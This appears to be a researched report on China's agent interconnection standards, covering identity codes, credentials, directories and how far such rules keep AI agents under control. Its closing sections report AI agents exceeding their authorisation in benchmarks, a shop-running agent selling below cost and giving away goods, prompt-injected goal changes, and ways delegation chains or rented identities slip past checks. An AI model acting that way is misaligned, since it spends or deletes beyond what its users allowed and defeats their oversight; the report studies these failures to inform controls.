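| Social governance | Government services; courts; public safety; cities; public tendering | Explore (all five) |

Chinese officials choose such verbs with some care in policy documents, so the pattern probably means that the three bodies are more willing to commit to agents in factories and on farms than in courts and government offices, where a mistake could deprive someone of their rights.

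Some sectors have fuller plans in other policies. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a Chinese policy translated by CSET, has two appendices on how industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals should deploy large models. CSET's editors call the appendices unusually detailed for a national AI policy and note the emphasis on agents.

The Implementation Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance is not on that list, although the document covers agents that help approve credit and catch fraud. This may be because banks have their own regulator.

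Oversight depends on the risk of the setting. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", CAC and the sector's regulator decide where agents may operate. They can require a company to file details of its agent, submit it for testing and recall it if it proves faulty. For office work and entertainment, the government will rely on companies' own assessments, reports to officials, platform rules and industry pledges. It also wants industry bodies to run a voluntary credit system that marks down companies for false advertising or hiding defects.

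The document does not list the sensitive sectors. A company whose agent helps workers claim unpaid wages can find its product among the 19 scenarios, but can't tell whether it needs to file anything. Geopolitechs expects strict testing and auditing for agents in finance, medicine, government, courts and policing. That seems likely, but only the regulators can confirm it.

### A car's agent, from protocol to certificate

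Transport shows how China's technical, standards, sector and international work on agents could connect. A car's agent might plan a route, book a charger on the way, and query the city's traffic agent about closed roads.

The car's agent could first use the national protocol, GB/Z 185-2026, to prove its identity, find the charging company's agent and send it a booking in a format both can read. The protocol does not test whether the car's agent plans good routes or correctly interprets a warning about ice.

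Sector documents would have to cover that. National Business Daily reported that in May 2026 MIIT was moving several guiding documents on AI in cars towards approval, including one on how to evaluate the large models used in vehicles. A laboratory could use such a document to test the agent's model. A mandatory transport standard could then make some of the tests conditions of sale, for instance by banning any agent that changes driving settings without the driver's consent. The Implementation Opinions support mandatory standards in transport but don't list them or give dates.

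If regulators classed the agent as sensitive, the carmaker would have to file it and have it tested. The three bodies want independent laboratories to test agents, and want certifiers to accept each other's results so that a company doesn't pay for the same test twice. The registration platform would show the certificate, which the charging company's agent could, in principle, check before accepting a payment.

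A laboratory needs the identity code to record which agent it tested, and a regulator ordering a recall needs it to find every copy of the faulty agent. But a code that stays the same through every software update would make the certificate misleading. If the carmaker replaced the model in March, a certificate from January would appear to cover an agent that the laboratory hadn't tested. The Implementation Opinions contain no rule for deciding which updates require a new test.

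Transport also shows how domestic work can feed into international rules. In June 2026, international regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving, and China had a leading role in it, according to Yicai's *First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Approved* (2026). A country with its own tests and data can draw on them in such negotiations. But a driving regulation is weak evidence of how other countries would receive a Chinese protocol for messages between agents.

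### The international track

Abroad, the three bodies mainly want China to help write international standards, Chinese open-source projects to gain influence, and Chinese companies to sell agents. To support those sales, officials will advise companies on foreign rules and help them adapt their agents to local law and culture.

These aims can conflict. A Chinese company selling agents in Germany has to follow European rules and will probably support whatever protocols its German customers already use, which gives those customers less reason to adopt AIP. China's influence through open-source software doesn't depend on AIP, since a popular Chinese framework could just as well support MCP and A2A.

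SAC and its partners are nevertheless promoting the national series abroad. According to CCTV News's *Identity Cards for AI!* (2026), they released an English translation at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, and plan Russian and Arabic versions and joint promotion with the countries of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* predicts that China will refine its protocols at home before proposing them to ISO, IEC and ITU, and advises European companies to watch for such proposals.

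### Guidance first, obligations later

SAC issues guidance early for fast-moving technology and decides later what to make binding, a method it calls agile standardisation. SESEC reports that SAC hopes to build industry agreement quickly, fill gaps in regulation and set the limits of compliance early, so that standards lead innovation.

The first stage went quickly for agents, taking about ten months from the July 2025 initiative to SAC's approval of the series. SAC plans to recruit organisations to test the identity code and give feedback before making it mandatory. SAC's Zhu Meina said only that this change would come at a suitable time (Fu Lili, 2026, *Seven National Standards on Agent Interconnection Released*). Standards for auditing agents and for trading between them will follow, but SESEC says it is unclear whether they will be mandatory.

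This method lets companies find mistakes in a design before anyone has to follow it, and a guiding document is easier to change or drop than a law. Companies also learn early what may become compulsory, so they can plan for it.

How well the method works depends on the trials, and the 27 organisations in the December 2025 group could easily have missed problems. If a flaw affects one installation in 20, the chance that 27 independent trials all miss it is about 25% (0.95^27). The real chance is probably higher, because the trials were not independent. Huawei, Tsinghua and Inspur all helped write the series they were trying out, and a small company that had no part in the drafting might struggle with a passage the drafters found obvious. Inspur says it confirmed that the standard works in real business settings, but Ma Aiping's report gives no failure rates, costs or comparison with MCP.

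Officials also make voluntary guidance sound obligatory. Zhu Yanran reports that Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, said the series set basic principles and an entry threshold for the industry. Nobody has to follow the documents, but companies that hear this from the institute that led the drafting may reasonably decide to comply now. Those that do will already have spent the money by the time SAC asks for feedback on a mandatory version, so they will have less reason to object.

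### A programme without a budget

The Implementation Opinions contain no budget. In Geopolitechs' translation, the 38 measures have no deadlines, and few name a responsible body. The closing passage on implementation covers coordination, supporting policies and indicators for measuring progress.

The guidelines come with no funding, but Wang Xinrui, a partner at the law firm Shihui, told Caixin that they give government bodies, state-owned firms and technology platforms a policy basis for pilots and infrastructure. A hospital director or a manager at a state bank who wants to buy an agent can now cite a national policy if anyone questions the purchase. The three bodies also plan to open key sectors to trials and to attract suppliers through public tenders and competitions.

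Some of the money comes from local governments. Optics Valley, a high-technology district in Wuhan, plans to spend 1 billion yuan over three years to become a "city of agents", according to a June 2026 headline from Yicai. Local spending can move quickly, but a district that pays for agents wants companies and jobs on its own territory. It has no particular reason to require its agents to work with those of other cities unless Beijing makes that a condition.

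Zhu Yanran reports that SAC's parent body and MIIT are running 146 national AI standards projects, including standards for large models in steel, power, construction and transport, and safety standards for AI in finance, education, health and emergency management. By August 2026 China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Both totals cover all of AI and measure how much committees have written. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how many products follow the agent series.

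### Progress since July 2026

Most of the visible activity since the series came out has been promotion. At an event in Beijing in July, organisers issued the first batch of more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, CCTV News reported. The batch is small for a country whose officials talk of "massive numbers" of agents. It shows that the registration service can issue codes, but not that agents from different vendors can work together.

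In the same month, four government departments announced they would explore building network infrastructure for agents (National Business Daily, *20 Organisations Including Huawei and Alibaba*, 2026). On 14 September, organisers held a session in Shenzhen to promote the series to companies in Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau (Lin Jie, *Greater Bay Area Session on the Agent Interconnection Standards*, 2026).

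Companies have also been quick to make pledges. Thirty-one of them, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, signed a convention in July on how agents handle personal information, according to Leiphone's *Self-Discipline Convention on Personal Information Protection for Agents* (2026). A broader convention followed on 4 November at the annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The convention's 20 founding organisations included CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. Kuai Keji's *20 Leading Chinese Organisations Join Hands* (2026) describes it as a direct result of the measure on self-regulation in the Implementation Opinions.

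The signatories of the Wuzhen convention made eight commitments, on trust, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and wider access to the technology. The security commitment is the most concrete. The companies promised to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. They also agreed to share information about risks and respond to them together, according to Cui Shuang's *A Self-Discipline Convention for Secure Agent Interconnection* (2026).

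DoNews' *Self-Discipline Convention for Agents Released* (2026) points out that the convention has no binding force, so a company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty under it. DoNews suggests judging the convention by what happens in products: whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep the important records, and whether someone can find and stop a task that goes wrong. An outsider could check the first by using the product. Checking the other two would require access to a company's systems, but the signatories have promised only to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

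The infrastructure commitment casts doubt on whether the companies had settled on AIP. They promised to develop technologies and standards for registering, describing and finding agents just over four months after SAC presented a national series on the same tasks. They also promised "protocol compatibility and mutual recognition", which they would have little need for unless several protocols were going to continue side by side.

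Ao Li, another vice-president of CAICT, told Cui that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical validation. He thought it would need a trusted organisation to provide identity management and other shared services. He also wanted trials in specific settings to find out whether there was real demand, how well agents completed their tasks when connected, and what the whole arrangement would cost.

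## How does China's agent interconnection standard work?

Suppose a pump maker in Ningbo uses an AI agent to buy parts and arrange deliveries. The agent has to get 40 pallets of castings from a foundry in Hefei by Thursday. A haulage firm the pump maker has never dealt with uses another agent to sell space on its trucks. Each agent needs a way to check who runs the other and what it can do, and both need a common format for the order. GB/Z 185-2026 sets out one way to do this, the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP).

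| Part | Subject | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Sets out which services the agents rely on |
| 2 | Identity code | Gives the purchasing agent a unique number |
| 3 | Identity management | Covers its registration, account and credentials |
| 4 | Agent description | Lets it publish what it can do |
| 5 | Agent discovery | Lets it search for haulage agents |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Lets it agree a job with one of them |
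| 7 | Tool invocation | Lets it book a loading bay through the factory's software |

Ma Aiping reported eight documents, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the article names only these seven subjects. The list that SESEC took from SAC's press conference also has seven entries, numbered 185.1 to 185.7, and Cao (2026) counts seven in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*.

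The full text of the series is hard to find online, and the public explanations don't give the identity code's structure or the message formats. A sales listing for Part 2, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions the code's structure, format and encoding rules but doesn't give them.

The closest public design is a draft that researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications submitted to the IETF in January 2026. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the network into almost the same five areas as the national standard, and its code repository is named AIP-PUB. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it has no IETF endorsement. The national standard may well differ from it in places, but the draft shows how the steps that Chinese officials describe only in outline could work.

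### Five domains

Part 1 divides the network into five "domains", according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

| Domain | Who or what is in it | What passes between it and the agents |
|---|---|---|
| User | The pump maker's purchasing manager | Instructions and permissions, then results |
| Agent | The purchasing agent and the haulier's agent | Requests, offers and progress reports |
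| Management service | The registration and credential services | Applications for codes and credentials, and checks on other agents' credentials |
| Interconnection service | A directory and a message relay | Descriptions, searches, lists of candidates and group messages |
| Resource access | The factory's loading-bay software | Tool calls and their results |

The domains are areas of responsibility and need not be separate companies or computers. Liu and colleagues allow one system to cover several. A large platform could therefore register the haulier's agent, decide how high it ranks in the directory, and sell it the mapping tool it uses to plan routes. That would be convenient for a small haulier, but the platform would have a conflict of interest if it also owned a delivery business.

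### A code and a credential

The pump maker begins by applying to a registration service provider. Once the agent passes verification, the provider opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. The ministry's explanation does not cover what verification involves. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the Beijing design, proposed tying each identifier to the digital identity of the person or company that owns the agent, with trusted organisations such as telecom operators issuing it. Under that design, verification would establish that the pump maker exists and owns the agent, but it would show little about how well the agent buys castings.

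MIIT describes the codes as hierarchical, with each one belonging to a single agent. In their 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues suggest that a code could hold the registration centre, the company that provides the agent, serial numbers for the agent and the running copy, and a check code. A made-up code with those fields might look like this:

| Registration centre | Provider | Agent | Running copy | Check code |
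|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03 | 4512 | 027 | 02 | 29 |

The check code catches typing mistakes. In this example, it is the remainder after dividing the other eleven digits, read as one number, by 97. If a clerk types 4521 instead of 4512, the remainder changes from 29 to 63 and the software rejects the code. But anyone can calculate a check code, so a code that passes the check doesn't prove that the agent using it is the one that registered.

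The credential supplies that proof. It could be a digital certificate, which relies on a pair of linked keys. The purchasing agent keeps one key private, and the certificate links the other, public key to the agent's code. The credential service signs the certificate so that any change to it can be detected. Other agents can then use the public key to check whether the agent they are dealing with holds the matching private key.

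What counts as "a single agent" is less clear. In a busy month the pump maker might run 50 copies of its purchasing agent. If each copy has its own serial number, the provider can suspend a hacked copy and leave the other 49 working, but if they all share a code, it has to stop all 50 or none. Separate numbers seem better here, but they would create a lot of paperwork for a system that starts and closes copies every few minutes.

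### Finding a haulier

The purchasing agent next submits a description of itself to the directory. In the Beijing draft, this is a structured text file listing the agent's code, abilities, technical characteristics and the interfaces others can use to reach it. The directory's operator checks for the required fields, reviews the description, publishes it and can later remove it. The haulier's agent already has a published description, which lists flatbed trucks in Zhejiang and Anhui for loads of up to 20 tonnes.

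The purchasing agent then searches for a haulier that can move 40 pallets from Hefei to Ningbo by Thursday, and gets back a ranked list. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using a search engine rather than the internet's domain name system, which looks up the address for an exact name. Many hauliers could fit the pump maker's request, so the directory has to interpret it and rank them by how well they would do the job. Agents may also contradict each other. The paper's example is weather agents from different providers that return conflicting forecasts.

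The ranking could decide which hauliers get work, but neither MIIT's explanation nor the Beijing draft contains a rule for it. The haulier wrote its own description, and a reviewer who checks that every field is complete won't find out that its trucks are usually late. A useful directory would also need delivery records or customer ratings, and someone would have to stop hauliers from faking them.

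The haulier may also have registered with a different provider. Liu and colleagues' draft makes searches across providers optional and limits them to providers that trust each other. CCTV News lists "cross-domain discovery" among the national series' subjects, so the series may go further. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues suggested arranging registration servers in a tree, with one root server at the top. This would make it easier to keep the directories consistent, but whoever ran the root server could have a lot of power over which providers took part.

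### Checking identities and agreeing the job

MIIT says that two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. With certificates, the purchasing agent could check the haulier's agent like this:

1. The haulier's agent sends its certificate.
2. The purchasing agent checks the credential service's signature and the expiry date.
3. It asks a verification service whether anyone has suspended or revoked the certificate.
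4. It sends a fresh random number, and the haulier's agent signs data that includes the number with its private key.
5. The purchasing agent uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.

An impostor could copy the certificate but would fail at the fourth step, because it lacks the private key. The haulier's agent runs the same checks in the other direction. On the ordinary web, usually only the website proves its identity this way, and the visitor logs in separately with a password. Liu and colleagues recommend building the checks on TLS 1.3, the security protocol that already protects much web traffic, so they don't require new cryptography.

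Part 6 defines three communication modes. In peer-to-peer mode, the purchasing agent exchanges messages with each partner separately, so it can ask three hauliers for prices without any of them seeing the others' bids. In group mode, a relay passes each message to several agents at once. After choosing a haulier, the purchasing agent might set up a group with the foundry's and the warehouse's agents, so that one message about a late truck reaches everyone. Hybrid mode combines the two in a single task.

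A relay also reduces the number of connections a group needs. Connecting 100 agents directly to one another takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 connections, but with a relay each agent needs only one, or 100 in all. The difference hardly matters for three firms arranging one delivery, but Du and colleagues warn that uncontrolled growth of direct connections could make large networks of agents inefficient and unstable.

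A common format ensures that agents can read each other's offers, but they still have to make a sensible deal. If the haulier's agent offers to deliver on Friday at half the price, whether the purchasing agent should accept depends on how badly the factory needs the castings. In the 2025 version of the Beijing design, the agent leading the task can go back to its user when a problem comes up, but only if it recognises the problem.

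### Booking the loading bay

Once the haulier is hired, the purchasing agent needs a place for the truck to unload. Under Part 7, it can call the factory's scheduling software as a tool. The steps in the Beijing draft resemble MCP's. The agent looks up which tools are available, sends a request to book a bay at 14:00 on Thursday, and receives a result such as "Bay 3, 14:00 to 15:00". A service between the agent and the tool controls what the agent may do. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the agent the least access it needs, which here would mean permission to book a bay but not to cancel someone else's booking.

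### A suspended credential

Two weeks later, a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key and starts ordering trucks in the pump maker's name. The pump maker notices and tells the registration service provider, which suspends the agent's credentials. The next haulier to check the credentials gets a warning and refuses the order. Once the pump maker has fixed the problem, the provider can reactivate the agent, presumably with a new key, or revoke its credentials permanently.

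How quickly a suspension works depends on how often other agents check the credential's status. If hauliers check only once a day, the thief may have up to 24 hours left, and about 12 on average. A suspension also doesn't switch off the real purchasing agent, which can still email suppliers or use any tool that doesn't check its credentials. MIIT's explanation doesn't cover who besides the owner can have an agent suspended, or how an owner could challenge the decision.

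### Comparison with MCP and A2A

MIIT justified the series partly by saying that MCP and A2A do not fully meet industry's needs. This claim is easier to judge one function at a time.

| Function | GB/Z 185-2026 | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each agent an identity | Registration service allocates a unique code | No agent code | Agent card names the provider, but no central service allocates codes |
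| Prove identity | Both agents authenticate before they interact | Login rules can protect access to tools | Card gives authentication details and can carry a signature |
| Describe abilities | Agent registers a description | Server lists its tools | Agent card |
| Find other agents | Search through a directory service | Outside its scope | Card at a standard web address; a directory is optional |
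| Give other agents work | One-to-one, group or hybrid | Outside its main purpose | One-to-one tasks |
| Call tools | Part 7 | Main purpose | Usually left to MCP |
| Suspend an agent | Provider suspends its credentials | Each tool's owner can block it | Each partner can block it |
| Keep audit records | SAC plans later standards | Left to operators | Left to operators |

The official case is strongest on identity. At SAC's press conference, Zhu Meina said there was no international consensus on managing agents' identities, a narrower claim than the ministry's. Du and colleagues' review broadly supports her. They found that MCP leaves much of its security to outside systems and needs shared rules for auditing, and they considered it an open question whether central platforms should allocate agents' identifiers. With MCP and A2A alone, the pump maker would have to warn each haulier separately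 about the stolen key, or rely on any login service they shared.

However, others have tried to fill the same gap without replacing A2A. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a registry that stores each agent's abilities, security policies, certificates and renewal dates. An agent's identity in the registry includes its identities under other protocols, so the agent could register once and keep using A2A. AgentUnion, a protocol covered in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), uses a domain name as the agent's identity, and an access point confirms it much as one would confirm ownership of a website. Central directories aren't new either. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) describes ACP, another agent protocol, as supporting both central registries and files that owners post at a known web address.

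None of these proposals has settled the matter, so China is filling a real gap. But only three of the standard's seven parts address it, mostly Parts 2 and 3 and to a lesser extent Part 5.

The claim looks weakest for interaction and tool calls. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues criticised MCP and A2A as too narrow, but also noted that A2A could optionally be used to implement their own Agent Interaction Protocol (also abbreviated AIP, but only one layer of their design). Their design is closely related to the national one, so if A2A can do that job there, it is hard to see why the national standard needs a different way for two agents to agree on a delivery. Group messaging is a real addition. For tool calls, the ministry gives no example of something that Part 7 can do and MCP can't.

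A defender of the full series could reply that parts designed to fit together are useful. MIIT wants identity checks and permissions to apply across registration, discovery, interaction and tool calls. The same code could then appear in both the haulage order and the loading-bay booking, so someone investigating the stolen key could connect them. With separate protocols, the scheduling software might record the pump maker's account but not which of its agents used it.

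But developers could probably get most of that by putting the Chinese identity code in A2A cards and MCP requests. They would need an agreed place for the code and a way to verify it, which is less work than a second set of rules for messages and tools. The Chinese open-source project *agent-protocol*, from openJiuwen, already provides software kits for both MCP and A2A, and its developers are also building an agent registry.

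AIP also has gaps. Liu and colleagues' draft gives every agent a function for exporting logs, which MIIT's otherwise identical list of the agent domain's functions omits. The 2025 design also had extra protocols for billing and for monitoring agents as they run, but none of the seven national parts is about either. SAC plans to cover auditing and trading between agents in later standards. Until then, the pump maker and the haulier can use AIP to establish who placed an order, but must agree separately on what records to keep and how to pay.

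### From guidance to a mandatory code

All seven parts are guiding documents, so the pump maker and the haulier are free to ignore them. Yan Cui's *National Standard for Agent Interconnection Released* (2026) reports Zhu as saying that this status would also leave companies room for trial and error. Foreign companies have usually paid little attention to guiding documents, which carry the code GB/Z, because they are voluntary. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) advises these companies to stop judging Chinese standards by their current rank, since guidance increasingly leads to full national standards and may later become a condition of selling in China.

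The identity code is the part most likely to become mandatory, since SAC plans to require it after the trials. In Yan's report, Zhu refers to "standards related to the identity code", which could mean Part 3 as well as Part 2. Including Part 3 would make sense, because a mandatory code is of little use without rules for registering agents and suspending their credentials.

SESEC thinks that all AI agents operating in China may soon need a code. A rule limited to agents that deal with other companies would apply to the purchasing agent but not to a programmer's private coding assistant. It would still cover most cases where a stranger needs to know whom an agent works for, with a much smaller burden.

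Reports put the number of drafting organisations at either just over 30 or more than 70, and the higher figure has more support. In Yan's report, Fan Bin, an MIIT official, counts more than 70, including universities and research institutes, with over 100 experts among them. Economic Daily's *Meeting Held in Beijing to Promote the Agent Interconnection Standards* (2026) gives the same figure, citing Liu Xiangang, a vice-president of CESI. Ma Aiping's lower figure may cover only a core group, but none of the reports explains the difference.

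Fan said the drafters had received more than 600 public comments and built a prototype to check the main functions. By late June 2026 more than 50 companies were running trials, up from 27 organisations in the first group in December 2025. CESI has released an open-source reference implementation of AIP, which gives developers a working version of the protocol to copy. This code will probably do more for adoption than the documents, since a haulier with two programmers would rather download working code than build from a specification.

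CESI and its partners want to issue more identity codes after the first batch of about 2,000 in July 2026. On 21 July they launched a campaign to promote AIP in a hundred cities and districts, which they plan to start with demonstrations in government services, education and healthcare.

Other Chinese bodies are working on overlapping rules and services. In late July, the cybersecurity standards committee sought comments on a draft standard for the security of agent interactions. The draft recommends safeguards for identity checks, access control and communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). The same month, SAC added *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications*, which is separate from GB/Z 185-2026, to its plan for mandatory standards. The first binding national standard for agents could therefore be unrelated to AIP.

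Even the identity code may have a domestic rival. CAICT, the MIIT institute that works on networks for agents, has opened its own agent identity network to outside users (Securities Times, *CAICT Opens Its Agent Identifier and Identity Network to the Public*, 2026). The pump maker can register its agent with either system if the two recognise each other's identifiers, but otherwise it may need to register with both.

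## How far can such a standard keep agents under control?

Suppose the pump maker's purchasing agent orders 400 pallets of castings when its manager wanted 40. The agent has an identity code and a valid credential, so it passes all the foundry's checks and all 400 pallets leave Hefei, even though the identity system has worked as intended.

Controlling an agent involves at least five functions. Standards for identity, authentication and authorisation help with all of them, but with some much more than others.

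| Function | What the standards supply | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which agent acted | A unique code, and proof that the agent holds the matching key | Registration services must check who really runs it |
| Limiting what it may do | A common way to state and check permissions | Operators choose the limits; training affects what the agent does within them |
| Watching it | A name to look up in the records | Operators must keep records and notice problems |
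| Stopping it | A way to suspend its credentials | Operators must halt the program itself |
| Putting the damage right | Evidence of which agent and owner were involved | Operators repair the damage; courts decide who pays |

Many companies still can't tell their agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key and one deletes a customer database, the key won't show which one did it.

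Permissions are harder to get right than identities. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. With a limit of ¥500, software can block a ¥600 refund, but it will allow a ¥400 refund to someone who never bought anything. A thousand such refunds would cost ¥400,000. The operator could add a daily limit, and the developer could train the model to recognise suspicious claims, but an authorisation standard does neither. Chinese security guidelines from July 2026 leave some of this work to companies that use agents. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), these companies should assess an agent's security before using it and strictly control its permissions.

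An identity code helps investigators search the logs if someone has kept them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. But logs mostly help after a failure, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people also need to judge an agent's actions while it runs, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

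When something goes wrong, an identity record can lead a court to the agent's registered owner, but it doesn't settle whether the owner has to pay. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that responsibility is also hard to divide, because one company may have made the model, another built the agent, and a third deployed it.

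### What a valid signature proves

The foundry's check on the order shows only that someone with the agent's private key signed exactly that message. The software has no information about what the manager wanted, so an order for 400 pallets passes even if the manager wanted 40.

The manager could have attached a signed limit of 50 pallets to the agent's credential. The foundry's software could then have refused the order for 400. So credentials can help enforce limits, but only limits that someone thought of in advance and wrote in a form that software can check, unlike "Order enough for June."

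Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate a token or certificate, not the model, its instructions or its next action. An agent can pass every check and exceed its authority a moment later because hostile text has changed its goals, it has called the wrong tool, or a new version of the model behaves differently.

### A registered agent that misreads its task

In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine in its office. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with improved models and oversight tools, it did much better there. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

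The agent's job was to set prices and choose stock, so it could do most of this without exceeding its permissions. An identity code would have shown the newspaper which agent gave away the console, but nobody was in doubt about that. A rule against selling below cost would have helped more, and the operator could have added one without a national standard.

Models have improved since, but in tests they still often exceed their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks involving private data, money and file deletion in simulated environments. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the model and set-up, according to a summary in *DelegationBench* (2026). They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when someone tried to manipulate them. A valid credential wouldn't have prevented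 any of these failures. The tasks focus on situations where overstepping is a risk, so the rates in everyday office work are probably lower.

### An agent that nobody registered

A thief's agent without a code can't authenticate itself, so a haulier that requires one will turn it away, but the thief can look for another haulier that doesn't. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese identity system, separate from GB/Z 185-2026, that they helped build for the state. Registration is voluntary, but they expect pressure to register to grow as more services require it.

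Turning away every unregistered agent would also exclude honest ones, perhaps including those of foreign customers who have no way to register. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest stricter identification for consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. This seems the most promising use of a registry against unregistered agents, because a bank, for example, can enforce it whether or not the agent cooperates. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency.

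A fraudster can also register in someone else's name. In He and colleagues' system, a person passes a face check once and can then link any number of agents. If a fraudster pays someone ¥1,000 to take the check and then links 500 agents, each agent costs ¥2. The police can trace any of these agents, but they will find the person who was paid rather than the fraudster. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, like those that have formed around other real-name systems.

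### An agent that delegates to others

Suppose the pump maker lets its purchasing agent spend ¥50,000, and the agent hires a logistics agent, which hires a customs agent. Under the usual safety rule, each agent may pass on only permissions it holds. The logistics agent might get ¥20,000 and the customs agent ¥5,000, but neither could get ¥60,000.

This rule doesn't limit total spending. If the purchasing agent authorizes five helpers to spend ¥20,000 each, every helper is within the original ¥50,000 limit, but together they can spend ¥100,000. Someone has to keep a shared record of what the whole group has spent.

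Even the basic rule is hard to enforce across companies. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf, handles a single step of delegation well. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a longer chain trace a permission back to the person who first gave it. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If one service has a permission called "book" and another has one called "manage orders", software can't easily tell whether the second is wider. The Chinese industry ministry's explanation of GB/Z 185-2026 covers authorisation between two agents, but has no rule for passing permissions down a chain.

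A chain of agents can also make it hard to tell which one acted. In He and colleagues' system, helpers that run through the same connector as their parent agent sign with the same key, so a signature shows that one of the group acted but not which one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate identity for every running agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for overseeing the whole chain. That would be simple if the pump maker ran all three agents, but the customs agent belongs to a company the pump maker has never heard of.

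### A registration service that fails

Suppose the service that verifies credentials goes offline. If hauliers refuse agents they can't check, the pump maker's deliveries stop even though its agent has done nothing wrong. If they accept those agents, a thief with a stolen key can wait for an outage and use it then.

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If each job needs three such services, and they fail independently, jobs are blocked for about 26 hours a year. Hauliers could compromise by relying on recent checks for small orders and refusing large ones until the service returns. More agents will also mean more checks, and *AgentDID* (2026) warns that this will put heavy pressure on central authentication services.

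A hacked credential service would be worse than an offline one, because it could issue valid credentials to impostors. In October 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) launched a platform that gives each agent two certificates and keeps a tamper-proof log of registrations, according to IT168's *Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC Launch China's First Trust Infrastructure Platform for Agents* (2026). The log makes a false registration harder to hide, though it can't prevent one. The platform relies on the internet's domain name system, so a failure there could stop agents from finding each other.

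### Testing the Chinese rule on decisions

In Geopolitechs' translation, measure 6 of the Implementation Opinions calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it. The measure doesn't assign any particular decision to a category, so a laboratory couldn't yet test an agent against it.

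*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, offers one way to start. The operator declares which tools the agent may use, how many times a task may pass from one agent to another, and which actions need human approval, based on how easily someone could undo them. Applied to the pump maker, the Chinese categories might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
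| Compare hauliers' prices | Nothing to undo | Agent |
| Reserve a loading bay | Yes, automatically | Agent |
| Order castings with a cancellation fee | Yes, at a cost | Agent, with the user's authorisation |
| Delete the only copy of the order records | No | User |

Reversibility isn't a perfect guide. An agent that reads a colleague's salary file has changed nothing, but the colleague would still object.

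Decisions reserved for the user are the easiest to test, if the operator enforces that restriction outside the model. An inspector can check, for example, that the agent has no permission to delete records, whatever it tries to do. Decisions that need authorisation are harder to test, because the agent often has to recognise that it should ask.

A laboratory would have to watch the agent work as well as ask it what it would do, because *DelegationBench* found that models ask for permission less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should. The laboratory should also examine every step, since an agent can deliver the right castings after reading files it had no permission to open. And it should penalise needless questions, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

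Detecting rare failures takes many tests. An agent that oversteps in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without overstepping (0.99^300). At that 1% rate, an agent that handles 10,000 orders a year would overstep about 100 times. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without overstepping, and the result would apply only to tasks like those tested.

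Someone also has to decide what counts as overstepping. In a sample from AuthorizationBench, an automated judge agreed with a human on this 97% of the time. The judge sometimes treated background information as permission where the human read the instructions more narrowly. For example, if the manager says "sort out the late castings" and an old email mentions that the company usually pays for express delivery, the judge might consider express delivery authorised while the human might not. If 3% of verdicts were open to dispute, that would be 30 in 1,000 runs, enough to determine whether an agent passes a test that allows ten failures.

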